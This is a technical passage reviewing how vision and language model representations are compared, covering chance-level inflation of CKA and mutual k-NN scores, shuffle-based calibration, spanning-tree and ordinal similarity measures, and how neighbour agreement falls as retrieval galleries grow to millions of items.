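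The $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of a model's centered kernel, which measure how much the vectors vary along each of their main directions. PR is the participation ratio, which measures how many directions the variation is spread across. It equals 50 if the vectors vary equally along 50 directions and not at all along the rest, and it is close to 1 if nearly all the variation is along one direction.

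For noise with 4,096 neurons and 1,024 items, the participation ratio is about 818. In OpenLLaMA, a language model several thousand neurons wide, the highest value in any layer is 202 for the version with 3 billion parameters, 229 for the 7 billion version and 261 for the 13 billion version. When OpenLLaMA is compared with 17 vision models, these values give chance levels of 0.16 to 0.19 in the layers where chance is highest. In the middle layers of LLaMA-1, the chance level is only 0.05 to 0.08. Actual shuffles matched the formula with a median error below 0.1 percent.

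These levels are far below 0.80, but they rise with model size within a family. Gröger and colleagues found the same for vision models. Across pairs of models from the same family, the size of the correction they applied correlated at 0.88 with the combined width of the two layers.

They also ran the noise test on other scores. Together with the results above, it gives these chance levels:

| Score | Level for unrelated representations | What raises it |
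|---|---|---|
| Mutual k-NN | $k/(n-1)$, or 0.0098 for ten neighbours among 1,024 items | More neighbours, fewer items |
| CKNNA | Low, as for other neighbour-based scores | More neighbours, fewer items |
| Linear CKA | $d/(n+d)$ for noise; up to about 0.2 for the language models above | Higher effective dimension, fewer items |
| Debiased CKA | 0 on average | Nothing |
| RSA with ranks | Close to 0 | No visible effect of width |
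| Procrustes similarity (the fit after the best rotation) | Depends on width | Wider layers |
| Mean canonical correlation | Highest when width and number of items are about equal | Width close to $n$ |
| SVCCA | Hardly depends on width | It first reduces each layer to a few directions |

### Searching for the best layer pair

The layer search of 2024 adds a second source of inflation, because the highest of many chance scores tends to exceed their average.

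Suppose chance scores have mean $\mu$, and the probability that one of them exceeds $\mu$ by $t$ or more is at most $e^{-t^2/2\sigma^2}$, where $\sigma$ describes their spread. With $M$ layer pairs, the probability that at least one does so is at most $M$ times as large. That bound drops below 1 only when $t$ passes $\sigma\sqrt{2\log M}$, and from there it falls quickly, so the expected maximum cannot lie much further out:

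$$\mathbb{E}[\text{maximum}]\le\mu+C\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$$

Gröger and colleagues show that $C=3$ is enough and that the layers need not be independent. Two networks with two layers each have 4 layer pairs, which gives $\sqrt{2\log M}$ a value of 1.67. A 12-layer vision model and a 32-layer language model have 384 pairs, which gives 3.45. So searching 96 times as many pairs only about doubles the possible inflation. Mutual k-NN has a spread of about 0.001, so a search over 384 pairs would raise its chance level from 0.0098 to at most about 0.014.

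This is an upper limit, and neighbouring layers of a real network are so similar that searching them amounts to fewer independent tries. Gröger and colleagues demonstrated the inflation with simulated models whose layers were all independent and had eight times as many dimensions as there were items. In these models, the highest CKA rose as the number of layers increased from 2 to 128.

In real models, the number of layer pairs searched hardly affects the maximum CKA score expected by chance. *From Plato to Aristotle* compared the average maximum on shuffled data with the highest chance level of any single layer pair. Over 136 pairs of models, the two differed by 0.00006 on average. Searching across layers still raises the chance level of the maximum, because the search includes the layers with the highest effective dimension. Depth therefore affects that level mainly through which layers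 a model has.

### Calibration step by step

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects with one procedure, null calibration, which works for any score with a known maximum:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers with the correct pairing, and record the highest, $T_{\text{obs}}$.
2. Shuffle the items of one model, so that photos and captions no longer belong together. Use the same shuffle for all of that model's layers.
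3. Compute all the layer pairs again and record the highest score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new shuffles, between 200 and 500 times.
5. Put $T_{\text{obs}}$ and the shuffled maxima in one list and sort it. The threshold $\tau$ is the value that marks off the top 5 percent. With 500 shuffles, it is the 476th of 501 values, counted from the lowest.
6. Rescale, so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect score stays 1:

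$$T_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{T_{\text{obs}}-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

Using the same shuffle for every layer preserves the similarity between a model's layers, so each maximum computed after shuffling comes from the same kind of search as the observed maximum. When the team instead calibrated each layer pair separately and then took the maximum, the simulated scores still rose with the number of layers.

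For a mutual k-NN score of 0.16 and a threshold of 0.013, the calibrated score is $(0.16-0.013)/(1-0.013)\approx0.149$. The correction is small and nearly the same for every pair of models.

With CKA, the threshold is larger and varies with the model. For example, using the averages in *From Plato to Aristotle*, the smallest BLOOMZ language model has a raw score of 0.336 and a threshold of 0.135, so its calibrated score is $0.201/0.865\approx0.232$. The largest has a raw score of 0.384 and a threshold of 0.184, so its calibrated score is $0.200/0.816\approx0.245$. Calibration reduces the gap between the two models from 0.048 to 0.013.

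The same shuffles also give a p-value, which is the share of scores in the list that are at least as high as the observed one. If the models are unrelated, the procedure returns a calibrated score above zero at most 5 percent of the time. This limit accounts for the search over layers and does not depend on how the noise is distributed.

### The rerun on 204 model pairs

Gröger and colleagues then repeated the 2024 experiment with the same 1,024 Wikipedia items, 12 language models and 17 vision models. For each score, they measured how strongly its value correlated with the language model's capability rank across all 204 pairs. A correlation near 1 means that more capable language models nearly always score higher.

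| Score | Correlation with capability, raw | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual k-NN, $k=10$ | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| CKNNA, $k=10$ | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The result for neighbours held under stricter and looser thresholds, and when bits-per-byte replaced the capability ranks. The main evidence from 2024 was based on mutual k-NN, so the correction barely changes it.

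The loss in the global scores is less clear-cut. The correction roughly halves the correlation, from 0.86 to 0.45, but leaves it well above zero. The correlation also measures how steady a rise is rather than how large it is, so a slight but steady rise can have a high value. That may be why Huh and colleagues saw only a very weak trend in CKA where the rerun found a raw correlation of 0.86. The 204 pairs are also not independent observations, since they combine just 12 language models from three families.

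The choice of vision models also affects the results. The Procrustes results use only the four DINOv2 models because the calculation takes a lot of computation. Gröger and colleagues also report an older statistic, the RV coefficient, for this subset. It is mathematically identical to linear CKA on centered data. The correlation falls from 0.92 to 0.31 for the subset, compared with 0.86 to 0.45 for all the vision models.

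Global similarity remained after the correction. All 204 pairs scored significantly above the shuffled data with both kinds of score, and most reached the lowest p-value that 500 shuffles allow, about 0.002. But the tendency of better language models to have higher global scores weakened. On their project page, Gröger and colleagues accept that a small global signal remains, and they do not rule out global convergence in larger or differently constructed settings.

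The row for debiased CKA is puzzling because calibration should leave this score almost unchanged. Its chance level is already zero at every layer pair, and with 1,024 items it typically fluctuates by only about 0.0014 under shuffling. In a simulation by the same team, calibrated CKA closely matched debiased CKA. Yet the correlation fell from 0.65 to −0.01 after calibration. When *From Plato to Aristotle* applied the same estimator to 187 pairs, the correlation moved from 0.37 to 0.36. The paper reports that the source of the disagreement could not be found. Until it is, the drop to −0.01 is weak evidence that the global trend was a product of chance. The raw correlation of 0.65 suggests otherwise, because width cannot have inflated it in the usual way.

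### Other estimators

Debiased CKA corrects for having a limited number of items. In neuroscience the neurons are limited too, since electrodes pick up only a small sample of a brain area. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, showed that debiased CKA is then too low. The numerator compares two different sets of neurons and stays correct, but the denominator compares each set with itself, and the chance similarity of every neuron with itself makes it too large. On average, each of the two populations multiplies the score by about

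$$\left(1+\frac{\gamma-1}{Q}\right)^{-1/2}$$

where $\gamma$ is the participation ratio of that full population and $Q$ the number of its neurons recorded. Two identical populations with 300 equally important directions and 200 recorded neurons each would score about 0.40 instead of 1. Chun and colleagues offer an estimator that removes this effect as well.

Researchers can read out every neuron of an artificial network. The correction by Chun and colleagues for missing neurons is therefore relevant to the Platonic debate only if one regards a layer as a sample from some larger, hypothetical layer. The choice of estimator can greatly affect the score. In simulations with a real shared signal, Gröger and colleagues found that the estimator by Chun and colleagues stayed near its maximum, while debiased and calibrated CKA gave much lower values that were close to each other.

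No estimator of CKA from a limited sample can be free of bias in general. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove this and recommend studying a related quantity that does have an unbiased estimator. Where CKA divides by the size of the two centered kernels, their distance subtracts one kernel $\bar k$ from the other kernel $\bar h$:

$$\mathrm{CKD}^2=\|\bar k-\bar h\|^2=\|\bar k\|^2+\|\bar h\|^2-2\langle\bar k,\bar h\rangle$$

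Each of the three terms has an unbiased estimator, and so does their sum. The variance of the estimate is at most proportional to $\mathrm{CKD}^2\epsilon+\epsilon^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the sum of one over the number of items and one over the number of neurons in each representation. This rate does not depend on the complexity of the inputs, so photographs need not require more samples than simple patterns. Adding only items or only neurons eventually stops helping.

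Xiong and colleagues say that shuffling has exposed overconfident claims, but object that it does not address the bias from sampling too few items or neurons. They acknowledge that their own distance has a drawback for comparing families of models because it depends on the scale of the vectors, so doubling all of one model's activations changes the result. A distance of zero means identical kernels, but no fixed value means "unrelated". Their tests cover random networks, image classifiers and recordings from macaque monkeys, but not language models.

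### Can calibration itself remove the trend?

In its reply, *From Plato to Aristotle* accepts the need for a correction but questions its use on a maximum over layers. For mutual k-NN, all layer pairs of all models have the same chance level, so calibration subtracts nearly the same amount from every maximum, and model pairs with clearly different scores stay in the same order. With CKA, each layer has its own chance level. The observed maximum comes from the layers that match best, while the shuffled maximum comes from the layers with the highest effective dimension. The procedure may therefore subtract the chance level of one layer from the score of another.

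In four of the five BLOOMZ sizes, the highest chance level is in the first two layers of the language model, but the best match with a vision model usually lies near the end of the network. The effective dimension of these early layers rises from 134 in the smallest model to more than 240 in the models with 1.7 billion parameters or more. From the smallest model to the largest, the threshold rose from 0.135 to 0.184, and the observed maximum rose by the same amount. But the threshold of the layer pair that produced the maximum stayed between 0.107 and 0.121.

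The researchers measured the trend as the rank correlation between CKA and language model size, averaged over 17 vision models. For BLOOMZ, calibration reduced the trend from 0.89 to −0.02. Subtracting the threshold of the selected layer pair instead reduced it only to 0.76.

The team extended the test to three more model families, predicting the thresholds from the features of single models before computing any vision-language scores for the new models. It also repeated the comparison at two layers fixed in advance, the middle and the last, where score and threshold always belong to the same pair of layers.

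| Language models | Raw CKA, best layers | Calibrated, best layers | Calibrated, middle | Calibrated, last layer | Debiased CKA, best layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ, 5 sizes | 0.89 | −0.02 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| LLaMA-1, 3 sizes | 0.68 | −0.85 | 0.97 | 1.00 | −0.38 |
| OpenLLaMA, 3 sizes | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Pythia, 7 sizes | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

The thresholds followed the highest chance level closely in all four families, much as predicted. In Pythia, each doubling of model size raised the raw score by 0.024 but the threshold by only 0.0063, so the trend remained after calibration. The team had registered a prediction that calibration would lower the Pythia trend by at least 0.10, but it fell by only 0.034. This fits the general explanation that the trend disappears only if the chance level rises as fast as the score. The result also shows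 that global similarity above chance can rise with size even under the procedure that Gröger and colleagues designed.

LLaMA-1 does not fit the account of mismatched layers. Its highest chance levels and its best matches with vision models are both at 80 to 88 percent of the network's depth. Using the threshold of the selected layer pair left the trend at −0.91. Calibrating every layer pair before taking the maximum gave −0.88, although the team had predicted that this would keep the trend positive. From the 7B model to the 30B model, the chance level at these layers rose by 0.033, but the score rose by only 0.014, less than chance alone would have added. The correction therefore appears to have worked as intended in this family. Debiased CKA, which needs no threshold, also fell with size in LLaMA-1.

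The rise in scores at the middle and last layers supports global convergence in LLaMA-1. In the middle, raw CKA rose from 0.184 in the 7B model to 0.227 in the 13B model, while the threshold rose from 0.052 to 0.067. Neither position is obviously the right one, so the answer for this family depends on which layers one considers representative.

The fixed-layer results also have weaknesses. With only three sizes, a perfect ordering arises by chance one time in six. Within LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, the larger models are also deeper and wider. The results also depend on cutting off extreme activations, as Huh and colleagues did. Without that step, the trend in the middle layers of BLOOMZ reversed to −1.00 for CKA and −0.92 for mutual k-NN, with both scores corrected for chance. The choice of preprocessing can therefore undo local convergence as well as global convergence.

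Another comparison supports Gröger and colleagues. When the researchers used only the last layer and varied the size of the vision models instead, CKA above chance showed no trend (−0.04), while mutual k-NN rose (0.71). A search over layers cannot explain this difference.

The reply also tried to reproduce the original statistic, the correlation across all pairs. Over 187 model pairs, calibration lowered it from 0.50 to 0.40 for CKA and left it at 0.51 for mutual k-NN. The CKA correlation therefore fell by 0.10 more than the mutual k-NN correlation, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.24, whereas the figures from Gröger and colleagues imply a difference of 0.40. The correlations were already much lower than theirs before calibration, so the two analyses must differ in something else too. One known difference is that the reply did not include LLaMA 65B.

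The case against global convergence is therefore weaker than the first rerun suggested. Raw CKA is unsuitable for comparing models of different sizes, and nobody in this exchange defends it. After correction for chance, global similarity rises with model size in some families and at some layers. The correction makes almost no difference to mutual k-NN scores in either study.

### What shuffling cannot test

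Shuffling breaks every connection between the two models at once, so a score above those from shuffled data shows that some connection exists, but it may be a crude one. If the 1,024 items fell into 16 equal categories, such as birds, churches and maps, two models might agree on the categories but on nothing within them. Each item's ten nearest neighbours would then come from the 63 other items in its category, and the two models' lists would overlap only by chance. The expected score would be 10/63, or about 0.16, the same as the highest score of 2024. After calibration, the alignment would still appear strong and highly significant. Detecting agreement beyond categories would require shuffling captions only within each category, which would raise the threshold to about 0.16.

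Groups of related items also affect the p-values, whose guarantee assumes that items are interchangeable when the models are unrelated. Gröger and colleagues note that clustered items violate this assumption, as several photos from one Wikipedia article might, and that the shuffles must then preserve the cluster structure.

Each p-value applies to a single pair of models, so it does not test whether large models align better than small ones. Testing that requires shuffling the order of the models, and such a test has little power with a dozen language models from three families. Even a well-established trend would not reveal its cause. Comparisons with untrained networks address the separate question of how much of the similarity comes from training.

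A calibrated score of zero has a clear meaning, but other scores do not. Gröger and colleagues acknowledge that similarity has no true unit against which to check a calibrated score of 0.15. According to their project page, calibration also does not correct for the choice of items, differences between those items and the training data, or the selection of models to compare.

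## Same neighbours or same distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* points out that when a trend survives calibration in mutual k-NN but fades in CKA, the difference could be due to either the scale at which each metric compares representations or whether it uses distances.

The team therefore varied the two separately, which takes four scores:

| | Which items are linked | Whether the links are also equally long |
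|---|---|---|
| **Near items** | Mutual k-NN | Mutual k-NN, weighted by agreement on distance |
| **The whole set** | Spanning-tree overlap | Spanning-tree overlap, weighted by agreement on distance |

The trend should differ between the rows if scale explains the contrast, and between the columns if the use of distances explains it.

### Trees that connect every item

A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the items. One way to build it is to go through all pairs from the shortest distance to the longest, linking a pair only if no chain of earlier links connects its two items. With $n$ items, the tree has $n-1$ links.

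Suppose a vision model places five photos along a line: a spaniel at 0, a retriever at 1, a wolf at 3, a church at 7 and a cathedral at 8.5. Linking the closest pairs first joins the spaniel to the retriever (length 1), then the church to the cathedral (1.5), then the retriever to the wolf (2). The spaniel and the wolf are the next closest pair, but they need no link because the retriever already connects them. The last link joins the wolf to the church (4).

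Now suppose a language model puts the captions at the same positions, except that the spaniel and the retriever have swapped places. The wolf's caption is then linked to the spaniel's, while the other three links stay the same. The overlap score is the number of shared links divided by the number of links in a tree:

$$S_{\text{tree}}=\frac{|T_A\cap T_B|}{n-1}=\frac{3}{4}$$

Lengths do not matter here. Moving the cathedral from 8.5 to 20 would stretch one link and leave the tree unchanged.

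The team calls this score $H_0$ skeleton overlap. The term comes from persistent homology, a branch of topology that studies how separate points merge into larger pieces as a distance threshold rises. The links that merge pieces are exactly those of the minimum spanning tree.

### Weighting shared links by length

The two weighted scores keep the same links but give each shared link a weight between 0 and 1. To remove differences of overall scale, the team first divided each model's distances by their 90th percentile. If $\tilde D_A$ and $\tilde D_B$ are the rescaled lengths of one link in the two models, its weight is

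$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{|\log\tilde D_A-\log\tilde D_B|}{\tau}\right)$$

The weight is the ratio of the shorter length to the longer one, raised to the power $1/\tau$. A smaller $\tau$ makes the comparison stricter. For lengths of 0.45 and 0.50, the ratio is 0.9, and the weight is 0.9 at $\tau=1$, about 0.35 at $\tau=0.1$ and about 0.00003 at $\tau=0.01$. As $\tau$ grows, all weights approach 1, so the measure approaches the plain overlap.

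The experiment used the same 204 model pairs, 1,024 Wikipedia items, layer search and calibration procedure as Gröger and colleagues, with $k=10$ for the neighbour scores.

### Results on 204 model pairs

Without weights, all 204 pairs scored significantly above shuffled data on both measures. Both scores generally rose with the sizes of the language and vision models. Across the pairs, the two scores had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.968.

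The next table shows how much of the average calibrated score remained once the lengths counted, and how many pairs stayed significant.

| $\tau$ | Neighbours: score retained | Trees: score retained | Neighbours: pairs significant | Trees: pairs significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% | 100% | 98.5% |
| 0.001 | 0.7% | 0.9% | 100% | 85.3% |
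| 0.0001 | 0.08% | 0.23% | 89.7% | 40.2% |

As $\tau$ decreases to 0.01, the two scores fall almost in parallel. Both should fall, because a smaller $\tau$ lowers the weight of every link whose lengths do not match exactly. At $\tau=1$ the weight is the ratio of the shorter length to the longer, so a retained share of 85.6 percent means that the shorter length is roughly 14 percent below the longer for a typical shared neighbour.

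It is hard to say whether 14 percent is close agreement. If nearly all of a model's near neighbours lie at similar distances, two models could agree this well without matching any particular distance. Shuffling the captions does not rule this out, because it removes most of the shared neighbours along with their distances. A more direct control would keep the shared neighbours and shuffle only their distances.

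The gap between 89.7 and 40.2 percent at the strictest setting is weak evidence that local and global geometry differ. At $\tau=0.0001$, a link whose lengths differ by a tenth of a percent has a weight of only 0.00005, so the score depends on a few nearly exact matches. There are far fewer opportunities for such matches in the tree score, which covers 1,023 links, than in the neighbour score, which covers 10,240 places in neighbour lists.

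The number of significant tree scores at this setting also depended heavily on how the team measured distance. It was 82 of 204 in the main analysis and between 58 and 109 when the team rescaled by other percentiles. It rose to 123 when the team measured agreement on cosine similarity instead of distance. It fell to 13 with a Riemannian distance, which measures each link relative to how the vectors spread out around its endpoints.

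These choices mattered much less at the looser settings, where cosine similarity gave almost the same retained shares as ordinary distance. The Riemannian version retained 79.0 percent for neighbours and 72.4 percent for trees at $\tau=1$, and 25.8 and 20.4 percent at $\tau=0.1$, so the decline is not limited to straight-line distance.

### The flattening of the capability trend

It matters more whether weighted scores still rise with model size. To test this, the team computed the rank correlation between size and calibrated score within each model family, holding the other model fixed, and averaged the results. A rank correlation does not change if all scores shrink by the same factor.

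| What grows | Score | No weights | $\tau=1$ | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Neighbours | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Language model | Trees | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| Vision model | Neighbours | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| Vision model | Trees | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.41 | −0.17 |

The team tested the four declines from $\tau=1$ to $\tau=0.0001$ by reassigning the size labels within families in every possible way (17,280 for the language models and 124,416 for the vision models). All four were significant, with p-values of 0.016 or lower.

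But noise also lowers a rank correlation, and scores that depend on a few nearly exact matches are noisy, so the looser settings are more informative. By $\tau=0.1$, the trend with language model size has lost more than half its strength for neighbours and about half for trees. The trend with vision model size has hardly changed for neighbours and has weakened moderately for trees.

Larger language models share more neighbours with vision models, so the weighted score would rise along with the plain one if the lengths of shared links agreed equally well at every size. The early decline and flattening for language models suggest that larger ones agree with vision models no more closely, and perhaps less closely, on the distances to those neighbours. The layer search complicates this interpretation because it can select different layers at each value of $\tau$.

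### How much of the tree is global

The neighbour and tree scores may behave so similarly because links converge at both scales, or because the two scores measure much the same thing.

*From Plato to Aristotle* proves that the tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. When the construction reaches an item's shortest link, that item has no other links yet, so there is no reason to skip it. In the five-photo example, the spaniel and the retriever are each other's nearest neighbours, as are the church and the cathedral, and the wolf's nearest neighbour is the retriever. These pairs make up three of the tree's four links. The fourth, between the wolf and the church, connects the two groups.

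In general, if $p$ pairs among the $n$ items are each other's nearest neighbours, the tree has $n-p$ nearest-neighbour links and $p-1$ bridges. An item can belong to only one such pair, so $p$ is at most $n/2$. At least half of the tree's links are therefore nearest-neighbour links, which for WIT-1024 means at least 512 of the 1,023.

In the vision-language pairs that *From Plato to Aristotle* examined, about 88 percent of the shared tree links were nearest-neighbour links. The "global" score is therefore mostly mutual k-NN with $k=1$, which is more local than the "local" score with $k=10$. Overlap between nearest neighbours could produce much of the 0.968 correlation, so the correlation adds little evidence of shared large-scale structure. The models shared more bridges than expected by chance, but the study did not establish that the number of shared bridges rises with model size.

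An appendix to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* defends the word "global" with an example of two distant groups of points. With $k=10$, one group lies at 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 10, and the other at 32, 33 and so on up to 42. Every point's ten nearest neighbours are in its own group, so neighbour lists don't show how the groups connect, but the tree must include the link from 10 to 32. The appendix uses "global" to mean that the links together connect the whole set, even if most of them are short.

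That is a reasonable definition, but in this example the bridge has little effect on the score. One of the tree's 21 links crosses the gap, so two models that disagreed only about that link would still score 20/21, or about 0.95. The evidence for global convergence of links would be stronger if overlap among the bridges alone rose with model size.

### Distances to near neighbours

Gröger and colleagues also tested local distances using CKA with a Gaussian kernel. The kernel replaces the inner product of two vectors with $e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}$, where $d$ is the distance between them. The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how quickly the similarity fades with distance, so with a small $\sigma$ only very close pairs matter.

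At $\sigma=0.1$, the raw scores of vision-language pairs were near 1, but the calibrated scores were about 0, and most pairs did not differ significantly from shuffled data. At $\sigma=0.5$, calibrated scores rose with model size at first, then levelled off and fell slightly for the largest models. At $\sigma=2$ and $\sigma=5$, the similarity was significant but did not rise steadily with model size.

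The result at $\sigma=0.1$, on which Gröger and colleagues base their claim that distances to neighbours do not converge, is weaker evidence than it looks. The 2024 protocol scales all vectors to unit length, so two items with a cosine similarity of 0.875 are 0.5 apart. At that distance, the narrow kernel gives them a similarity of about 0.000004. Unless neighbours are much closer than that, each model's similarity table has ones on the diagonal and values near zero elsewhere. Two such tables are nearly identical even after the captions are shuffled, so the calibrated score could be zero even if the models agree on distances. The weighted neighbour score avoids this problem because it compares the distance to every shared neighbour.

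*Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) checks whether two images with a given cosine similarity have captions with about the same cosine similarity, and finds that vision and language models have "very different similarity structures". This is a strict test, since two models could rank all pairs by similarity in the same order and still fail it.

### Agreement on the order of distances

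Models may disagree on distances because they order the items differently, or because one model stretches distances that both place in the same order. CKA combines the two effects. *From Plato to Aristotle* separates them for the case in which model B's squared distances are an increasing function $\phi$ of model A's, plus independent random errors. With many items,

$$\mathrm{CKA}(D_A,D_B)\approx\frac{\mathrm{CKA}(D_A,\phi(D_A))}{\sqrt{1+\sigma_e^2/s^2}}$$

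where $\sigma_e^2$ is the variance of the errors and $s^2$ measures the spread of the stretched distances after centering. The numerator captures the effect of the stretching, which in extreme cases can bring CKA close to zero even without any errors. A low CKA score therefore does not show that the models order the items differently.

Comparing only the order of distances avoids this ambiguity. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (Soares, Gawade and colleagues, 2026) proposes two such measures. The triplet similarity index (TSI) compares the distances from one item to two others, and the score is the share of all such comparisons in which both models place the same item closer. The quadruplet similarity index (QSI) instead compares the distances within two separate pairs of items.

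If ties are rare, both indices average about 0.5 for unrelated representations, regardless of layer width or the number of items, so layer width does not inflate them the way it inflates CKA. If TSI is 1, mutual k-NN is 1 at every neighbourhood size, and the reverse is true when there are no ties.

QSI can detect differences that TSI misses. For example, one model places four points at 0, 1, 100 and 102, and a second places them at 0, 1, 100 and 101. From each point, the other three are in the same order of distance in both models, so TSI is 1. QSI compares distances between pairs that share no point. In the first model, the last two points are farther apart than the first two, and the second and fourth are farther apart than the first and third. Both comparisons become ties in the second model. Only the third comparison is unchanged, so QSI is 1/3.

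Soares and colleagues also show that both indices fall when a tight cluster moves as a whole or when the items inside it change places. Mutual k-NN stays at 1 in either case if $k$ is one less than the cluster size.

The indices are also robust to outliers. When the team moved 2 percent of the points in an artificial dataset far away, TSI stayed near 0.94, while CKA, CKNNA and mutual k-NN fell almost to zero. The neighbour scores fell because the test used inner products to find neighbours, so a very long vector could become a neighbour of many others. Scaling vectors to unit length, as in the 2024 protocol, should largely prevent this.

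Below a perfect score, TSI and mutual k-NN can differ widely. With 1,024 items, about 98 percent of the triplets compare two items that are both outside the first item's ten nearest neighbours. TSI therefore mostly measures the order of distant items, which Huh and colleagues had considered unimportant.

Soares and colleagues tested the indices across modalities on three CLIP models, comparing ImageNet photos with prompts that named their labels. Both indices rose from the smallest model to the largest, as did the models' accuracy. CKA fell from the medium model to the large one, as the vectors grew from 512 to 768 entries. But CLIP's image and text encoders are trained to agree on matched images and captions. Applying TSI and QSI to the 204 pairs of separately trained models would show whether larger models also agree more on the order of distances, and how much of the weak trend in CKA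 comes from stretching.

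## Neighbourhood size and the number of items compared

The number of neighbours a mutual k-NN score counts, relative to the size of the gallery, determines whether it measures agreement on fine detail or only on broad groupings. Ten neighbours are about 1 percent of 1,024 items but only 0.001 percent of a million, so a score with $k=10$ measures finer agreement in the larger gallery. In a gallery of 15 million items, 1 percent would be 150,000 neighbours.

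When $k$ is large enough, the score must be high for any two models. Two lists of $k$ items drawn from the same $n-1$ other items share at least $2k-(n-1)$ of them. With 1,024 items and $k=1{,}000$, the lists share at least 977, so the score is at least 0.977. At $k=1{,}023$, both lists contain all the other items, and the score is exactly 1.

In large galleries, only the ratio $q=k/n$ matters. Suppose the items are a random sample from one source, such as Wikipedia. For an item $x$, let $A_q(x)$ be the region around it that contains the nearest share $q$ of everything in the source, as model A arranges it, and let $B_q(x)$ be the same for model B. Then

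$$S\approx\text{average over }x\text{ of }\frac{P\big(A_q(x)\cap B_q(x)\big)}{q}$$

where $P$ is the probability that a new item from the source falls in both regions. If $k$ grows in proportion to the gallery, the regions stay the same and the score should hardly move. If $k$ stays at ten, the regions shrink, and the score measures agreement about an ever smaller surrounding of each item.

### Galleries of up to 15 million items

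Koepke and colleagues varied the gallery to test how fine-grained the agreement is. They always used the 1,024 items of WIT-1024 as queries, and searched for their neighbours in WIT-1024 itself, in a million image and caption pairs from English Wikipedia, and in 15 million pairs from LAION-400M, a collection of captioned web images. They mainly compared DINOv2-base with the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model, using the pair of layers that matched best on WIT-1024.

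Large collections contain many copies of the same picture, and a copy is likely to be the nearest neighbour of its original in any vision model. If the captions are also identical, the copy is the nearest neighbour in both models, and the score rises for a trivial reason. The team computed a 64-bit fingerprint of every image and counted two images as duplicates if their fingerprints differed by at most two bits. They also removed repeated captions, such as "coat of arms", which appeared 2,716 times in the Wikipedia pool, and "Patent Drawing", which appeared 10,027 times in the web pool. These steps reduced the Wikipedia pool from 3.58 million pairs to 2.39 million and the web pool from 20 million to 17.3 million. The two large galleries are random samples from these pools.

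Between the smallest gallery and the largest, the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008 at $k=10$ and from 0.058 to 0.001 at $k=1$. The score stayed stable when $k$ was set to $n/100$ (10, 10,000 and 150,000 neighbours).

The underlying counts are small. At $k=10$, the neighbour lists for the 1,024 queries have 10,240 places in total. The two models shared about 1,380 of these in the smallest gallery and about 80 in the largest. At $k=1$, they agreed on the nearest neighbour for 59 queries in the smallest gallery and for one in the largest. That last score is only a rough figure, because one more match would have doubled it.

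The formula above predicts the stability at $k=n/100$ for any two models, so observing it tells us little. The score also held when the gallery changed from Wikipedia to the wider web, which is somewhat more informative. However, that change complicates the results at fixed $k$, because the web gallery differs from the queries in kind as well as in size.

The fall at fixed $k$ does not depend on the choice of models. It also occurred with the larger DINOv2-giant and OpenLLaMA 13B, with the language models Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B, and with CLIP's image encoder. Choosing the best layers separately for each gallery size, up to a million, did not prevent it. Captions of about 500 words raised the scores but did not prevent the fall either.

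### Better neighbours, less agreement

In both models, neighbours were closer in the larger galleries. Between WIT-1024 and the million-item gallery, the average cosine similarity between a query and its neighbours at $k=10$ rose from 0.717 to 0.888 in DINOv2 and from 0.400 to 0.701 in OpenLLaMA. For vectors of unit length, this means that the distance fell from about 0.75 to 0.47 in DINOv2 and from about 1.10 to 0.77 in OpenLLaMA. These are decreases of only about a third, for a gallery a thousand times larger.

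The neighbours also match the query better in the larger gallery. One query is a photo captioned "Lighthouse on Schiermonnikoog", a Dutch island. In the small gallery, its nearest captions include ones describing a Welsh beach and a street in Vienna. In the million-item gallery, most are about the island or lighthouses elsewhere.

Koepke and colleagues' car example shows why agreement can still fall. Once the vision model can match the car's pose and the language model can match its make and model, each picks a better match than before, but they no longer pick the same item.

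A query in the first version of their paper illustrates this for language. Its caption describes a 2004 Volvo S80 photographed from the rear. The nearest caption among 1,024 describes a 1995 Holden station wagon, the nearest among 50,000 describes a newer Volvo, and the nearest among 500,000 or more describes a 2004 Volvo S80 photographed from the front. That last caption differs from the query's by one word, but the front and rear of a car look quite different, so a vision model is likely to match the query's image to another car seen from behind.

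A dense gallery contains many good candidates of this kind. Two models will select the same ones only if they weight pose, make, colour and setting similarly.

A variant of the score with a fixed radius shows that adding items does not by itself reduce agreement. Koepke and colleagues set each query's radius in each model to the similarity of its $k$-th nearest fellow query, and counted every gallery item within that radius as a neighbour. Because the two models' lists of neighbours could then differ in length, they divided the number of shared items by the number of distinct items across both lists. As the gallery of ImageNet photos grew from 1 to 49 images per class, the fixed-radius score stayed stable, while the score at fixed $k$ fell.

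### Pairs of models within one modality

Koepke and colleagues ran the same test within each modality to check whether the fall was specific to comparing images with text, since any two models might fail to agree on one neighbour among a million. At $k=1$, OpenLLaMA 3B and 13B scored between 0.59 and 0.62 at every gallery size up to a million, and DINOv2-base and DINOv2-giant scored between 0.35 and 0.45. Scores within a modality fell by at most a factor of two, compared with a factor of about fifty across modalities.

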